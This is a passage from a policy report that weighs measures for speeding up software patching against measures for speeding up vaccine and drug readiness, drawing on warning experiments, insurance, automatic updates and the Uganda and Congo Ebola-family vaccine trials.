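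Download records could show whether companies stop building known flaws into their products, but Sonatype would need to separate downloads by developers who sell in the EU from the rest. If the EU's rules work, the share of vulnerable Log4j versions should fall faster among developers who sell there. ENISA could also publish the median time between a maker's first report of an attack and the release of a fix, which it should be able to calculate from existing reports.

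Any assessment of these rules should also count their drawbacks, such as small makers leaving the EU market, products held up waiting for a testing body, and companies dropping open-source projects that are too expensive to check. The Commission will keep a public database of final liability judgments from the higher courts, but it will miss claims that companies settle privately. Insurers' records of what they pay, and of the security they demand before selling cover, may therefore show more about the directive's effect.

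## Do warnings, funding and purchasing rules work without a mandate?

Governments and buyers can speed uptake without ordering anyone to patch. They can warn people whose machines are vulnerable, pay the people who write patches, or buy only from suppliers that meet a security standard. Randomised experiments on warnings have usually found small effects. Software makers can probably achieve more by installing updates automatically, but one faulty update can break millions of machines at once.

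### Telling operators about Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let strangers read a server's memory, including passwords and private keys. It became public on 7 April 2014, and nearly all the best-known websites patched it within a day. Researchers who scanned the internet on 24 April still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded embedded devices, which owners often could not patch, and looked up e-mail contacts for most of the rest.

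The researchers split the 4,648 contacts into two groups at random. On 28 April they e-mailed one group a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to repair instructions. They waited until 7 May to e-mail the other group. They counted an operator as having acted once it had patched at least one listed machine.

| Time since the first e-mails | Warned operators who had acted | Operators not yet warned who had acted |
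|---|---|---|
| One day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, warned operators were 47% more likely to have acted, a difference of about 13 percentage points. The other group caught up after getting its e-mails, and both levelled off at around 57%. The experiment therefore shows that warnings led operators to act sooner, but not that they increased the share who eventually acted.

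Seventeen operators answered a follow-up survey, and all had already known about Heartbleed. They most often said that they did not control the remaining machines or that their own scans had missed them. The list of specific machines was probably more useful to them than the news of the flaw.

### Why most warnings fail

Later campaigns about less famous flaws did worse. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), researchers sent 35,832 reports of website flaws, but only 5.8% arrived. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed the problem. A month later, 74.5% of the sites were still exploitable, only marginally better than in an unwarned control group. Better AI could find more vulnerable sites to report, but it would not by itself get the reports read.

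Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, put the usual fix rate for such warnings at 20 to 30%. They interviewed staff at 24 companies that host or build websites. Most of these companies handle warnings routinely, but they consider fixing a flaw in a customer's site to be the customer's job, and their fees are too low to pay for much follow-up.

How a warning is sent makes a large difference to whether the recipient fixes the problem. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, studied 1,359 operators of German websites that were exposing private files. They found the operators' addresses by hand and randomly assigned each operator to receive a letter, an e-mail or nothing. Letters raised the fix rate by up to 25 percentage points compared with e-mails. Describing how an attacker might use the exposed files sometimes lowered the fix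 rate.

The largest measured effect came from warnings about the law. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) studied 4,754 German websites with a Google Analytics setting that broke privacy rules. After a warning, 56.6% of owners corrected the setting, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The rate was 33.9% for e-mails from computer scientists about a privacy problem and 76.3% for letters from legal researchers about a breach of the law. Changing the setting was easy and broke nothing, so the rates for software patches would probably be lower. The letters also worked partly because a mandate already existed, so they are poor evidence that warnings can replace one.

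Internet providers can apply more pressure by quarantining customers, which means cutting off their connection until the problem is fixed. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes an experiment on home devices infected with Mirai, the malware used in the 2016 attack on Dyn. Quarantine led to a high rate of repair, while e-mail alone had no observable effect. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, applied quarantine to vulnerable machines. Customers may also need help with repairs. In a separate survey of 17 people with infected devices, only four could complete every repair step.

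Sending warnings through official intermediaries can also help. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) concerns a mistake that lets strangers change the records directing visitors to a website. Researchers asked 168 national response teams to pass on warnings and let each team compare its progress with the others'. After three campaigns, operators had fixed 97.96% of the affected domains and 53.59% of the affected servers. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports a fix rate of at most 20% for a 2017 campaign that wrote directly to operators about the same mistake. The higher figures cover a longer period and include fixes that operators would have made anyway.

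### CISA's warnings and free scans

CISA searches the internet for systems with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use, and its regional staff warn the owners by phone or e-mail. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, each warning identifies the device, gives its internet address and explains how to deal with the flaw.

CISA sent 1,754 warnings in 2023, and owners resolved more than 800 of the problems, as The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot* reports. This rate, nearly half, is well above the usual rate for researchers' e-mails, perhaps because people trust a call from a government office. But CISA had no unwarned group for comparison, and some owners might have acted without a warning. In the Heartbleed experiment, more than a quarter of operators had begun patching before anyone wrote to them. CISA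 could measure the effect by warning a randomly chosen group of owners a week before the rest.

CISA also scans the internet-facing machines of organisations that sign up and sends them regular reports for free. Recipients asked for the reports, so they are less likely to mistake them for spam. CISA says participants typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year. That figure compares participants' exposure before and after they signed up, and organisations that volunteer may already have been planning improvements.

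### Paying people to write patches

Warnings to operators achieve little if nobody has written a patch. When the Heartbleed flaw was found in OpenSSL, the software protected much of the web but received almost no funding. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, then organised funding for full-time OpenSSL developers.

Alpha-Omega now does this for other projects. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and one of the fund's donors, says Alpha-Omega's grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and better tools for releasing software. An engineer can sort incoming reports, reproduce a flaw, write and test the fix, and prepare the release, which might take a volunteer several weekends.

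In 2025 Alpha-Omega gave $5.8 million to 14 projects and completed more than 60 audits and similar engagements, according to OpenSSF, the industry foundation behind it. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 52 vulnerabilities fixed in the foundation's work on critical projects that year. That count would leave out some of the benefit, since a better release process can speed up every later patch.

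Some audits include repairs. OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges reviews of open-source software, spent $2.8 million on auditing and administration in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its programme covers choosing reviewers, testing the code, fixing flaws and checking the fixes.

In March 2026, Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million more (Linux Foundation, 2026). AWS says the money should help projects keep up with AI-generated reports of flaws. Assuming an engineer costs $200,000 a year, it would pay for about 60 engineers for one year. In mid-2026, Woeste (2026), who works at OSTIF, still described maintainers as undersupported.

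None of these organisations has published how much faster funded projects fix flaws. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, reported in 2024 that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. But well-run projects may also attract money more easily. The best indirect evidence comes from Project Glasswing, where companies with paid engineers fixed flaws much faster than volunteers did.

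### What Cyber Essentials proves

A buyer can require suppliers to hold a security certificate. Since 2014, Britain has required one called Cyber Essentials for some central government contracts, mainly those involving personal information or certain IT services. The certificate covers firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, malware protection and security updates. A firm assesses itself for the basic version, and an outside body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires an assessor to test the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

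Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) shows that the contract rule leads firms to join the scheme. Of the current and former certificate holders surveyed, 35% said the rule was their main reason for joining. About 31% of large private firms held the certificate in 2023, but only 0.2% of firms with fewer than ten staff did.

In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said the government could "now prove" the scheme works, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. An earlier official figure was 80%. Neither figure separates the certificate's effect from existing differences between firms that get certified and firms that don't. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 12.5% chance. If all the careful firms and none of the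 careless ones got certified, certified firms would be 92% less likely to make a claim even if the certificate had no effect.

Some evidence suggests that firms which sign up were already safer. Pye Tait asked certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. But people may overestimate their own diligence. One large employer said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching.

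Pye Tait's evaluation cannot settle the question, because it did not measure attacks or match the two groups it surveyed, which were 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. The minister also said that organisations which require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the survey, only 8% of holders had noticed such a reduction, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

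The evidence for the controls themselves is stronger. Pye Tait cites a 2015 study in which the controls protected against 99% of 200 flaws that attackers could reach over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 smaller firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 flaws and partly dealt with another 29%. It is less clear how many firms adopt the controls because of the certificate.

Firms may respond more to harm than to guidance. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), the share of medium and large businesses that said they followed Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30% in a year. Organisations that had suffered a damaging incident were more likely to improve on all five controls, while those with only minor incidents showed no clear change.

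A fairer test would take firms that got the certificate only to keep a government contract and compare their insurance claims with those of similar firms whose contracts did not require it. FedRAMP's patch rule for cloud companies could allow a similar comparison in the United States.

### Insurance conditions

Insurers can refuse cover, limit payouts or offer better terms to firms with good security. Geneva Association (2026), a report from an insurance industry research body, describes an airport that Allianz refused to insure partly because staff could log in remotely without a second proof of identity. Insurers can also pass on warnings, as they did in March 2024 with advice on patching a Citrix flaw.

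In a survey by Sophos, which sells security products, 76% of companies had spent more on security in order to apply for insurance. The survey did not measure whether the spending prevented attacks.

Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen studied American insurance contracts from 2019 to 2022 and found that insurers relied heavily on firms' own answers to questionnaires, though outside security scores may predict claims better. Those scores made no meaningful difference to premiums. Insurers mostly limited their risk by capping payouts, which gives a firm little reason to improve its security. But the study found that firms' security got no worse after they bought insurance, which removes one objection to using insurance to encourage better defences.

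Insurers can change their conditions at each yearly renewal, much faster than Congress can pass a law. But they can only influence firms that want cover. In another survey, 32.5% of respondents either did not know whether their policy included free security services or were unaware that it did.

### Updates that install themselves

With automatic updates, nobody has to read a warning or hire a technician. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Duebendorfer and Frei used Google's server logs to track how quickly users updated their browsers. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the latest version, compared with 24% of Opera users, who had to reinstall the whole browser. Google makes Chrome, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways, but the gap is far larger than any warning produced.

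Nappa and colleagues examined a wider range of programs in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015). They followed 1,593 flaws on 8.4 million computers and found that programs with automatic updates were patched significantly faster. Automatic updates also protect households and small firms that have no security staff, provided the maker turns them on by default. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to do this for many new products.

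However, the owner gives up some control. An update may restart a machine during a shift, remove a useful feature or invalidate a safety certificate. Attackers can also hijack the update system. In 2020, SolarWinds, which makes network management software, disclosed that up to 18,000 customers had installed an update containing a backdoor.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a file describing new patterns of attack. A mistake in the file made the company's security program read memory it should not have touched. Because the program ran deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole system, and many machines crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already been affected. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the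 largest American companies at $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not the kind of file that caused the crashes. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed before engineers could stop it. A day's wait between stages would leave the other machines exposed for far less time than manual patching usually does.

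Staged release works less well against a hidden attack. The SolarWinds backdoor could stay inactive for up to two weeks, so early users might have noticed nothing. Staged release can also miss ordinary defects that appear only under unusual conditions.

### Effect, cost and speed

The measures below have different goals, so their effects cannot be ranked on a single scale.

| Measure | Best available result | Main cost | Time to introduce | Main weakness in the evidence |
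|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mailed warnings | 13 points more operators acting after eight days | Scanning and finding contacts | Days | Heartbleed was unusually famous |
| Posted warnings | Up to 25 points more fixes than e-mail | Postage and finding addresses by hand | Weeks | German websites only |
| CISA's ransomware warnings | Nearly half of cases resolved | Regional staff | Already running | No unwarned group |
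| Funding maintainers | 52 flaws fixed in 2025 | Millions of dollars a year | Months to hire people | No figures on speed |
| Cyber Essentials | 92% fewer insurance claims | Fees, assessments and staff time | Years to spread widely | Safer firms may sign up |
| Insurance conditions | 76% of companies spent more to apply | Premiums and security spending | At each renewal | Does not measure attacks |
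| Automatic updates | 97% on the latest version after three weeks, against 24% | Engineering and rare mass failures | Weeks for some software, years for new devices | Old data on web browsers |

A government that wants results within weeks should expand phone warnings and free scanning, because CISA already has the staff and systems. Automatic updates offer more protection for phones, browsers and home devices, where a failed update rarely endangers anyone. Hospitals and power companies have more to lose from a bad update, so they need staged releases and a way to undo changes. A patch deadline is also most likely to add protection at these organisations.

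The evidence on funding has the largest gap, even though maintainers are receiving more AI-generated reports than they can handle. Alpha-Omega could fill much of the gap by publishing each project's median time from report to patch before and after its grant. It should publish the same figures for projects that applied but received nothing, since AI tools may have made all projects faster.

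## Do advance approvals and stockpiles shorten the wait for vaccines and drugs?

A browser update can reach most users within three weeks, but a vaccine takes much longer because people have to test it, make every dose and deliver it. Governments can do part of this work before an outbreak by agreeing trial plans, reviewing data, storing doses and paying factories to stay ready. Recent outbreaks suggest that this preparation can save months, but mostly when it fits the virus that arrives.

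### Two days of design in an eleven-month wait

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna, an American company working with government scientists, had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the design | 11–13 January | 2 |
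| Making and checking a first batch | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Main trial in 30,000 people | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

Designing the vaccine took less than 1% of the total time, so a model that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Human trials took about three quarters of the time. In the main trial, researchers had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the vaccinated group with the unvaccinated group.

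The two-day design time is a little misleading because it followed years of groundwork. Scientists studying MERS, a related disease, had already learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies recognise. Moderna had also spent years on mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. Designing a vaccine for a virus without that groundwork could take far longer.

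The table has no row for production because the US government paid companies to make doses during the trials, knowing it might have to throw them away. Even so, another four months passed before every American adult was eligible for a dose, and most people in the poorest countries waited much longer.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission. It aims for the world to have accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments with emergency authorisation, and vaccines that regulators have authorised and factories are ready to make at scale, all within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Giving people the doses comes after the 100 days.

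Moderna's main trial alone took 126 days, so doing the same steps slightly faster wouldn't meet the target. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for epidemic vaccines, wants scientists to make prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. When a new virus appeared, researchers could adapt the prototype made for a related virus and start human trials almost at once, Devex explains. Regulators would have to authorise the first doses on early evidence, such as antibody levels, while larger trials continued.

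In a 2024 modelling study of Covid-19, Barnsley and colleagues estimated that a vaccine available after 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021. The estimate assumes the early vaccine would have worked as well as the real ones.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) is a temporary body that tracks the target. Its latest *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), published in January, concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases IPPS follows had moved to a later trial stage since the previous year's scorecard. Research funding for priority diseases other than Covid-19 fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year, before the large American cuts of 2025, though funding for technologies that can serve many diseases rose by 21%. IPPS exists to promote the target, so it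 has a reason to stress the shortfalls, but the outbreak that began four months after the report bore out much of its warning.

### What governments can settle beforehand

| Preparation | What it can save | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved trial plan and trained staff | About two months, judging by Uganda | Supply enough cases to show whether a vaccine works |
| Data sent early to regulators | Weeks at the FDA, perhaps months elsewhere | Replace missing data |
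| Approval on animal evidence | The human efficacy trial | Prove that the product works in people |
| Platform approval | Some safety tests and factory set-up | Show that a vaccine protects against a new virus |
| Stored doses | Manufacture and some shipping | Help against a virus nobody stocked for |
| Factories kept ready | Building, equipping and staffing a plant | Guarantee that the doses are good |

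The FDA set a much higher bar for Covid-19 vaccines than the basic standard for emergency authorisation, because healthy people would take them. It wanted a large trial, with at least half the participants followed for two months after their last dose. Emergency authorisation is temporary. Health workers must tell people they may refuse the product, the FDA can revoke the authorisation if the evidence changes, and the developer must still finish the studies needed for full approval.

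Sending data to the FDA early (a "pre-EUA submission") could have saved Moderna's vaccine at most 18 days, the length of the agency's review. Early submission could save more time if reviewers spotted a missing study years before anyone needed the result. Countries with smaller regulators may gain the most. Congo's regulator could have read much of the mpox vaccine's file before 2024, which might have shortened its three-month approval.

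### When animals stand in for people

Nobody can ethically infect people with smallpox or anthrax to test a drug. Since 2002, the FDA's Animal Rule has let it approve drugs and vaccines for such diseases on evidence from animals. Scientists must understand how the disease does its damage and how the product prevents it. They usually need results from more than one species, evidence on an outcome that matters to people (such as survival), and enough data to choose a human dose. They must still test the product's safety in people.

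Animal and antibody data have a mixed record of predicting how well mpox treatments and vaccines work in people. The FDA approved the drug tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018, partly because it saved monkeys infected with the mpox virus, but in 2024 two human trials found that it did not heal mpox sores faster than a placebo. The FDA also used antibody levels in people and protection in monkeys to infer, correctly, that the MVA-BN vaccine would prevent mpox. Studies of the 2022 outbreak later estimated that two doses were roughly two thirds to nine tenths effective.

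Tecovirimat might still work against smallpox, even though it failed in human trials against mpox. The animal studies measured survival after early treatment, while the human trials measured healing in people who mostly would have survived anyway. But a government that stockpiles a drug based on animal evidence should plan to test it in people as soon as an outbreak allows.

Developers may need this route for Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola that causes small, rare outbreaks. Health Policy Watch's *Novel Ways to Advance Sudan Ebolavirus Vaccine Candidates?* reports that experts turned to it when Uganda's 2022 outbreak ended. In *Single-dose VSV-Sudan virus vaccine protects from lethal Sudan virus infection*, macaques given a Sudan virus vaccine survived infection even when vaccinated only a week earlier. A vaccine against the more common Zaire species gave no benefit.

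### Platforms, stored doses and standby factories

A platform is a vaccine technology that developers can reuse by changing the part that matches the virus. Regulators have long let makers of seasonal flu vaccines change the strains every year without a new efficacy trial. A 2022 US law extended the idea by allowing the FDA to let companies reuse some data from an approved product when they develop another with the same technology.

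Vaccine platforms, which are technologies that can be reused against different diseases, already save time. The Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days in 2026 to make enough vaccine material for the first trials of a new Ebola vaccine, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026). The vaccine came from Oxford University, which had used the same technology against Covid-19.

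A vaccine platform's faults also carry over to new vaccines built on it. Oxford's Covid-19 vaccine caused rare blood clots, at a rate of about 15 per million first doses in Britain. That risk would be minor for someone exposed to Ebola but serious in a campaign to protect healthy people from a mild disease.

Stored doses avoid the wait for manufacture. Standby factories can make whatever is needed, but they can fail when the emergency comes. In 2012 the US government chose a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions as one of its emergency vaccine factories. In 2021 workers there contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of one Covid-19 vaccine with material from another, and congressional investigators later counted nearly 400 million doses lost to the plant's quality problems. A standby factory therefore needs regular work to keep its staff in practice, and the government has to pay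 for that work between emergencies.

### Uganda's two Sudan virus outbreaks

Uganda tried to test vaccines against Sudan virus in 2022 and again in 2025. The 2022 attempt started almost from nothing, and the 2025 attempt used what remained from the first. WHO's *Ebola trial candidate vaccines arrive in Uganda 79 days after outbreak declared* (2022) gives the dates for the first attempt, and *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial* (Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues, 2026) gives those for the second.

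| Step | 2022 outbreak | 2025 outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Government declares outbreak | 20 September | 30 January |
| Trial plan | Ready on day 13 | Kept from 2022 |
| Staff trained | Day 51 | Refresher course on day 1 |
| Approvals complete | Day 66 | Day 1 |
| First doses | Reached Uganda on day 79 | Already in Uganda |
| First participant vaccinated | Never | Day 4 |

WHO called the 79 days a historical milestone, because the same step had taken seven months in the West African Ebola epidemic. But the doses still arrived too late, because Uganda had found its last case on day 68 and the researchers had almost no recent contacts of patients left to vaccinate. The outbreak killed 77 of 164 people, according to *From reactive trials to regional vaccine sovereignty*.

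Stored doses alone would not have let the 2022 trial in Uganda start in time. WHO's expert panel took until day 57 to recommend which vaccines to test, and the last approvals came two days before the last case. Uganda needed that recommendation, the approvals and trained staff as much as the doses.

IAVI, a nonprofit vaccine developer, sent 2,160 doses in December 2022, and the researchers kept them in cold storage after the first attempt failed. In 2025 the team checked the temperature records with the manufacturer and called up as many as 100 trained staff. Makerere University Lung Institute in Kampala, which ran the trial, advanced the money until WHO and the health ministry could pay.

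The trial used ring vaccination, which means vaccinating the contacts of each patient. Researchers randomly assigned rings to get the vaccine immediately or later, and compared how many people fell ill in each group. More than 130 people in 17 rings took part (Gupta, 2025, *What it takes to launch a world-first vaccination trial during an outbreak*). The whole outbreak had only 14 cases and four deaths.

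A trial this small probably could not show whether the vaccine worked. *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* recounts that the Guinea trial of Ervebo, the first Ebola vaccine, included 98 rings, and cases appeared in only four of those that had to wait. Even that trial missed its planned statistical threshold. If Uganda had eight waiting rings with the same risk, there was about an even chance that none of them would have had a case, and the trial could not then have distinguished a perfect vaccine from a useless one. *Five Hot Topics in Tropical Medicine* noted that the Uganda trial's full results were unpublished, and in September 2026 Muttamba and colleagues wrote that Sudan virus still had no licensed vaccine.

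The comparison shows that preparation cut more than two months from the time needed to start a trial. For a rare virus, researchers may have to combine results from several outbreaks, which they can do only if each trial starts this quickly. The fall from 164 cases to 14 does not show that the vaccine contained the outbreak, because Uganda also traced and isolated contacts.

### An approval that stopped at the border

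Congo's long wait for the mpox vaccine was a different problem, because a vaccine was already licensed abroad. Those approvals did not bind Congo's regulator or settle who would supply the doses and who would pay for any injuries they caused.

African governments are trying to shorten the regulatory delay by building regulators that can rely on one another's decisions. IPPS says nine African regulators meet WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning system, and the African Medicines Agency has begun work. Stockpiles and liability would still need separate agreements.

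In 2026, health agencies tried to avoid a repeat. CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) describes a plan that CEPI, WHO, UNICEF and others published in November, before anyone knew whether the new Ebola vaccines worked. The plan calls for settling liability and the order of regulatory approvals while the trials are still running.

### Congo in 2026: prepared for another species

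Bundibugyo virus had caused only two known outbreaks before Congo declared a third on 15 May 2026. Researchers had concentrated on the Zaire species, and companies saw no reliable market for a Bundibugyo vaccine. In June, Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, called the gap "a clear-cut case of market failure" in *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*.

Preparing for the wrong species also delayed the discovery of the outbreak. The rapid test clinics use most often detects the Zaire species but not Bundibugyo, which delayed confirming and isolating patients, according to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026).

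The early steps then went quickly. CEPI signed its first contracts within two weeks of the emergency declaration, and researchers gave volunteers the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case. Reaching that stage took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic of 2014, even though work on a Zaire vaccine had already begun.

The later steps were much slower. The main trial, Tumaini, began in late October, more than five months after the declaration. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) reports that the first vaccine tested was Ervebo. Ervebo was already licensed, and countries have been able to draw on an emergency stockpile of it since 2021. But researchers first had to decide whether a vaccine made for another virus species was worth testing, and then organise a trial during an epidemic.

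IPPS has said that vaccine efficacy trials in the 2014 epidemic began six months after WHO declared an emergency. In 2026 the gap was a little over five months. Over those twelve years, the time to a first human dose fell far more than the time from an emergency declaration to an efficacy trial.

On 30 November, day 199 of the outbreak, researchers gave the first trial participants Oxford's vaccine, the first designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus to be tested for efficacy. By then Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Between 21 October and 30 November, the country confirmed about 450 new cases a week.

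The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses, so this time manufacturing should not delay the first campaigns, but finding the right people to vaccinate might. Lurie and Kelland, who work at CEPI, wrote in August that Congo's surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective vaccine campaign. By early November, nearly two weeks into the trial, researchers had set up only four rings, although the country had counted nearly 11,000 cases.

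The order in which vaccines reached people also suggests that a platform's readiness can matter more than having the best design on paper. In June, a candidate based on the same technology as Ervebo had the strongest evidence from animals. Oxford's vaccine had very little, but it was the quickest to manufacture and reached people first. Moderna's mRNA vaccine followed on 3 August and should join the main trial soon.

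If someone had taken a Bundibugyo vaccine through early human trials and stored doses beforehand, as IAVI did for Sudan virus, the trial might have begun within days or weeks instead of after 199 days. Eastern Congo is harder to work in than Uganda, so matching Uganda's four days is probably too optimistic. Even with a two-month delay, the trial could have started in July.

### American policy in late 2026

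The United States has been the largest funder of research on most of the diseases IPPS tracks, so its decisions affect everyone's preparations. In August 2025 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for medical countermeasures, ended 22 mRNA projects. Officials valued them at about $500 million, which IPPS thinks was the most the contracts could have paid. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and said the money would go to other platforms.

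The government also closed Project NextGen, which was developing better Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and a network of centres searching for antiviral drugs. That leaves companies and foreign funders to pay more of the cost of such work, which is most useful if it is finished before an outbreak.

The government still funds some emergency vaccines. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 30* records that BARDA funded two Bundibugyo candidates based on the technology behind Ervebo. The State Department also supports CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, which is paying for Moderna's mRNA vaccine, even though another part of the government has cut funding for mRNA technology.

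Congress has also been slow. Parts of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main US law on the subject, lapsed in September 2023. Negotiators agreed on a renewal in December 2024, but party leaders dropped it from a spending bill at the last moment. The Strategic National Stockpile received about $980 million in 2024. In 2022, government auditors found that it held most of the recommended kinds of product but often too little of each.

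### Wrong guesses, lost trust and expired stock

Critics say governments will prepare for the wrong disease, and Congo is a good example. Even closely related viruses may need separate vaccines, as the macaque study of Sudan virus showed. Preparing for each one is expensive, but not impossibly so. In 2018, Gouglas and colleagues estimated that taking at least one vaccine through early human trials for each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost $2.8–3.7 billion. That is three to four years of the US stockpile's budget.

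Some preparations help regardless of which pathogen causes an outbreak. Uganda's trained staff could have tested a vaccine against a different virus, and a respirator filters out all viruses. These general measures would be the most useful against an engineered pathogen, since nobody could stock a vaccine for it. They would also lose the least value when an attacker can choose which pathogen to use.

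A second objection is that a hurried authorisation can damage trust. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for Covid-19 patients on weak evidence, and it revoked the authorisation in June after the drug failed in trials. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

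In both cases officials acted before they knew enough, and the swine flu campaign went on to vaccinate millions of healthy people. Offering an unproven product inside a trial is safer, because participants know it is experimental and officials can stop its use based on the results. Some people will still refuse. The Ugandan team encountered vaccine hesitancy in 2025 and had to keep talking to communities during the trial. Delay can also damage trust if people see other countries using a vaccine that their own government has not approved.

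Stocks also expire. The United States once held about 20 million doses of MVA-BN but let them expire, and its stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses when mpox reached the country in May 2022. That is a strong reason to keep replacing stock, but products can last longer than their labels suggest. In a long-running programme of the FDA and the US military, 88% of the drug batches tested were still good at least a year after their expiry date. Uganda's vaccine was usable after more than two years. Hospitals can also use stockpiled respirators and common drugs in their normal work before they expire, while the government buys replacements.

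### Where better design would help

IPPS describes AI tools that already help design vaccines, find new uses for old drugs and monitor disease. One, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicts which flu strains a vaccine should cover. But the Covid-19 timeline shows that faster design saves little time when scientists already know which part of the virus to target.

Drugs leave more room for improvement than vaccines do. Pfizer began work on its Covid-19 pill, Paxlovid, in March 2020, starting from a compound it had made against the SARS virus years earlier. Its chemists first made the pill's active ingredient in July, and the FDA authorised the pill in December 2021. Design took about four of the 21 months, a far larger share than for Moderna's vaccine, and would probably have taken longer without the older compound.

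Developers could also use better models to attempt products that nobody has managed to make, such as a broad-spectrum antiviral or one vaccine against every species of Ebola. Either would weaken the objection about guessing wrong. Both would be most useful if tested and stored before an outbreak.

Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, want the United States to be able to design a treatment in days and manufacture it in weeks. They say that an AI-designed protein must bind its target, be safe for people and be practical to manufacture, and that most candidates fail at least one of these requirements. Data on toxicity and immune responses would help, but it is often private or does not exist. They list standby factories, a faster approval route and full-scale exercises among the country's needs, and AI cannot supply any of these alone.

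The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for AI to have a central place in American biodefence, but says that the datasets, test facilities and experts have to be in place before a crisis. Current models could help build the datasets, which would help future models work better.

AI might shorten trials by picking the strongest candidate sooner or by finding an antibody level that reliably predicts protection. Regulators would need evidence that such predictions hold in people, which researchers can get only from trials like those in Uganda and Congo.

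### What the Congo trial can settle

allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026), a reprinted WHO statement, expects the first vaccine results in early 2027. Each possible result would point to a different delay.

- If Ervebo protects people against Bundibugyo, a useful vaccine was in storage when the outbreak began. The main delay was in deciding to test it and starting the trial, which an agreed protocol could have shortened.
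- If only the new vaccines work, the main loss was the time spent making and testing them after May. Earlier human trials and stored doses would have saved most of it.
- If none of them works, scientists need a better design, and the case for more capable AI becomes much stronger.

The trial could also end without a clear answer, if contact tracers cannot find enough rings. More capable AI would do little about that.

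If a vaccine works, one test of the November roadmap will be how many days pass before health workers have given most of the 620,000 doses. CEPI could make the comparison with faster AI more precise by publishing, for every candidate, how many days each step took and whether AI shortened it. The next outbreak of Sudan virus will allow another comparison if somebody has replaced Uganda's old doses by then.

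## Comparing defence gained with risk added

Patch deadlines, stored vaccines and stronger AI models all prevent some harm and cause some. Comparing them means estimating both amounts, which is easier for software because most of the quantities are measured in days and dollars.

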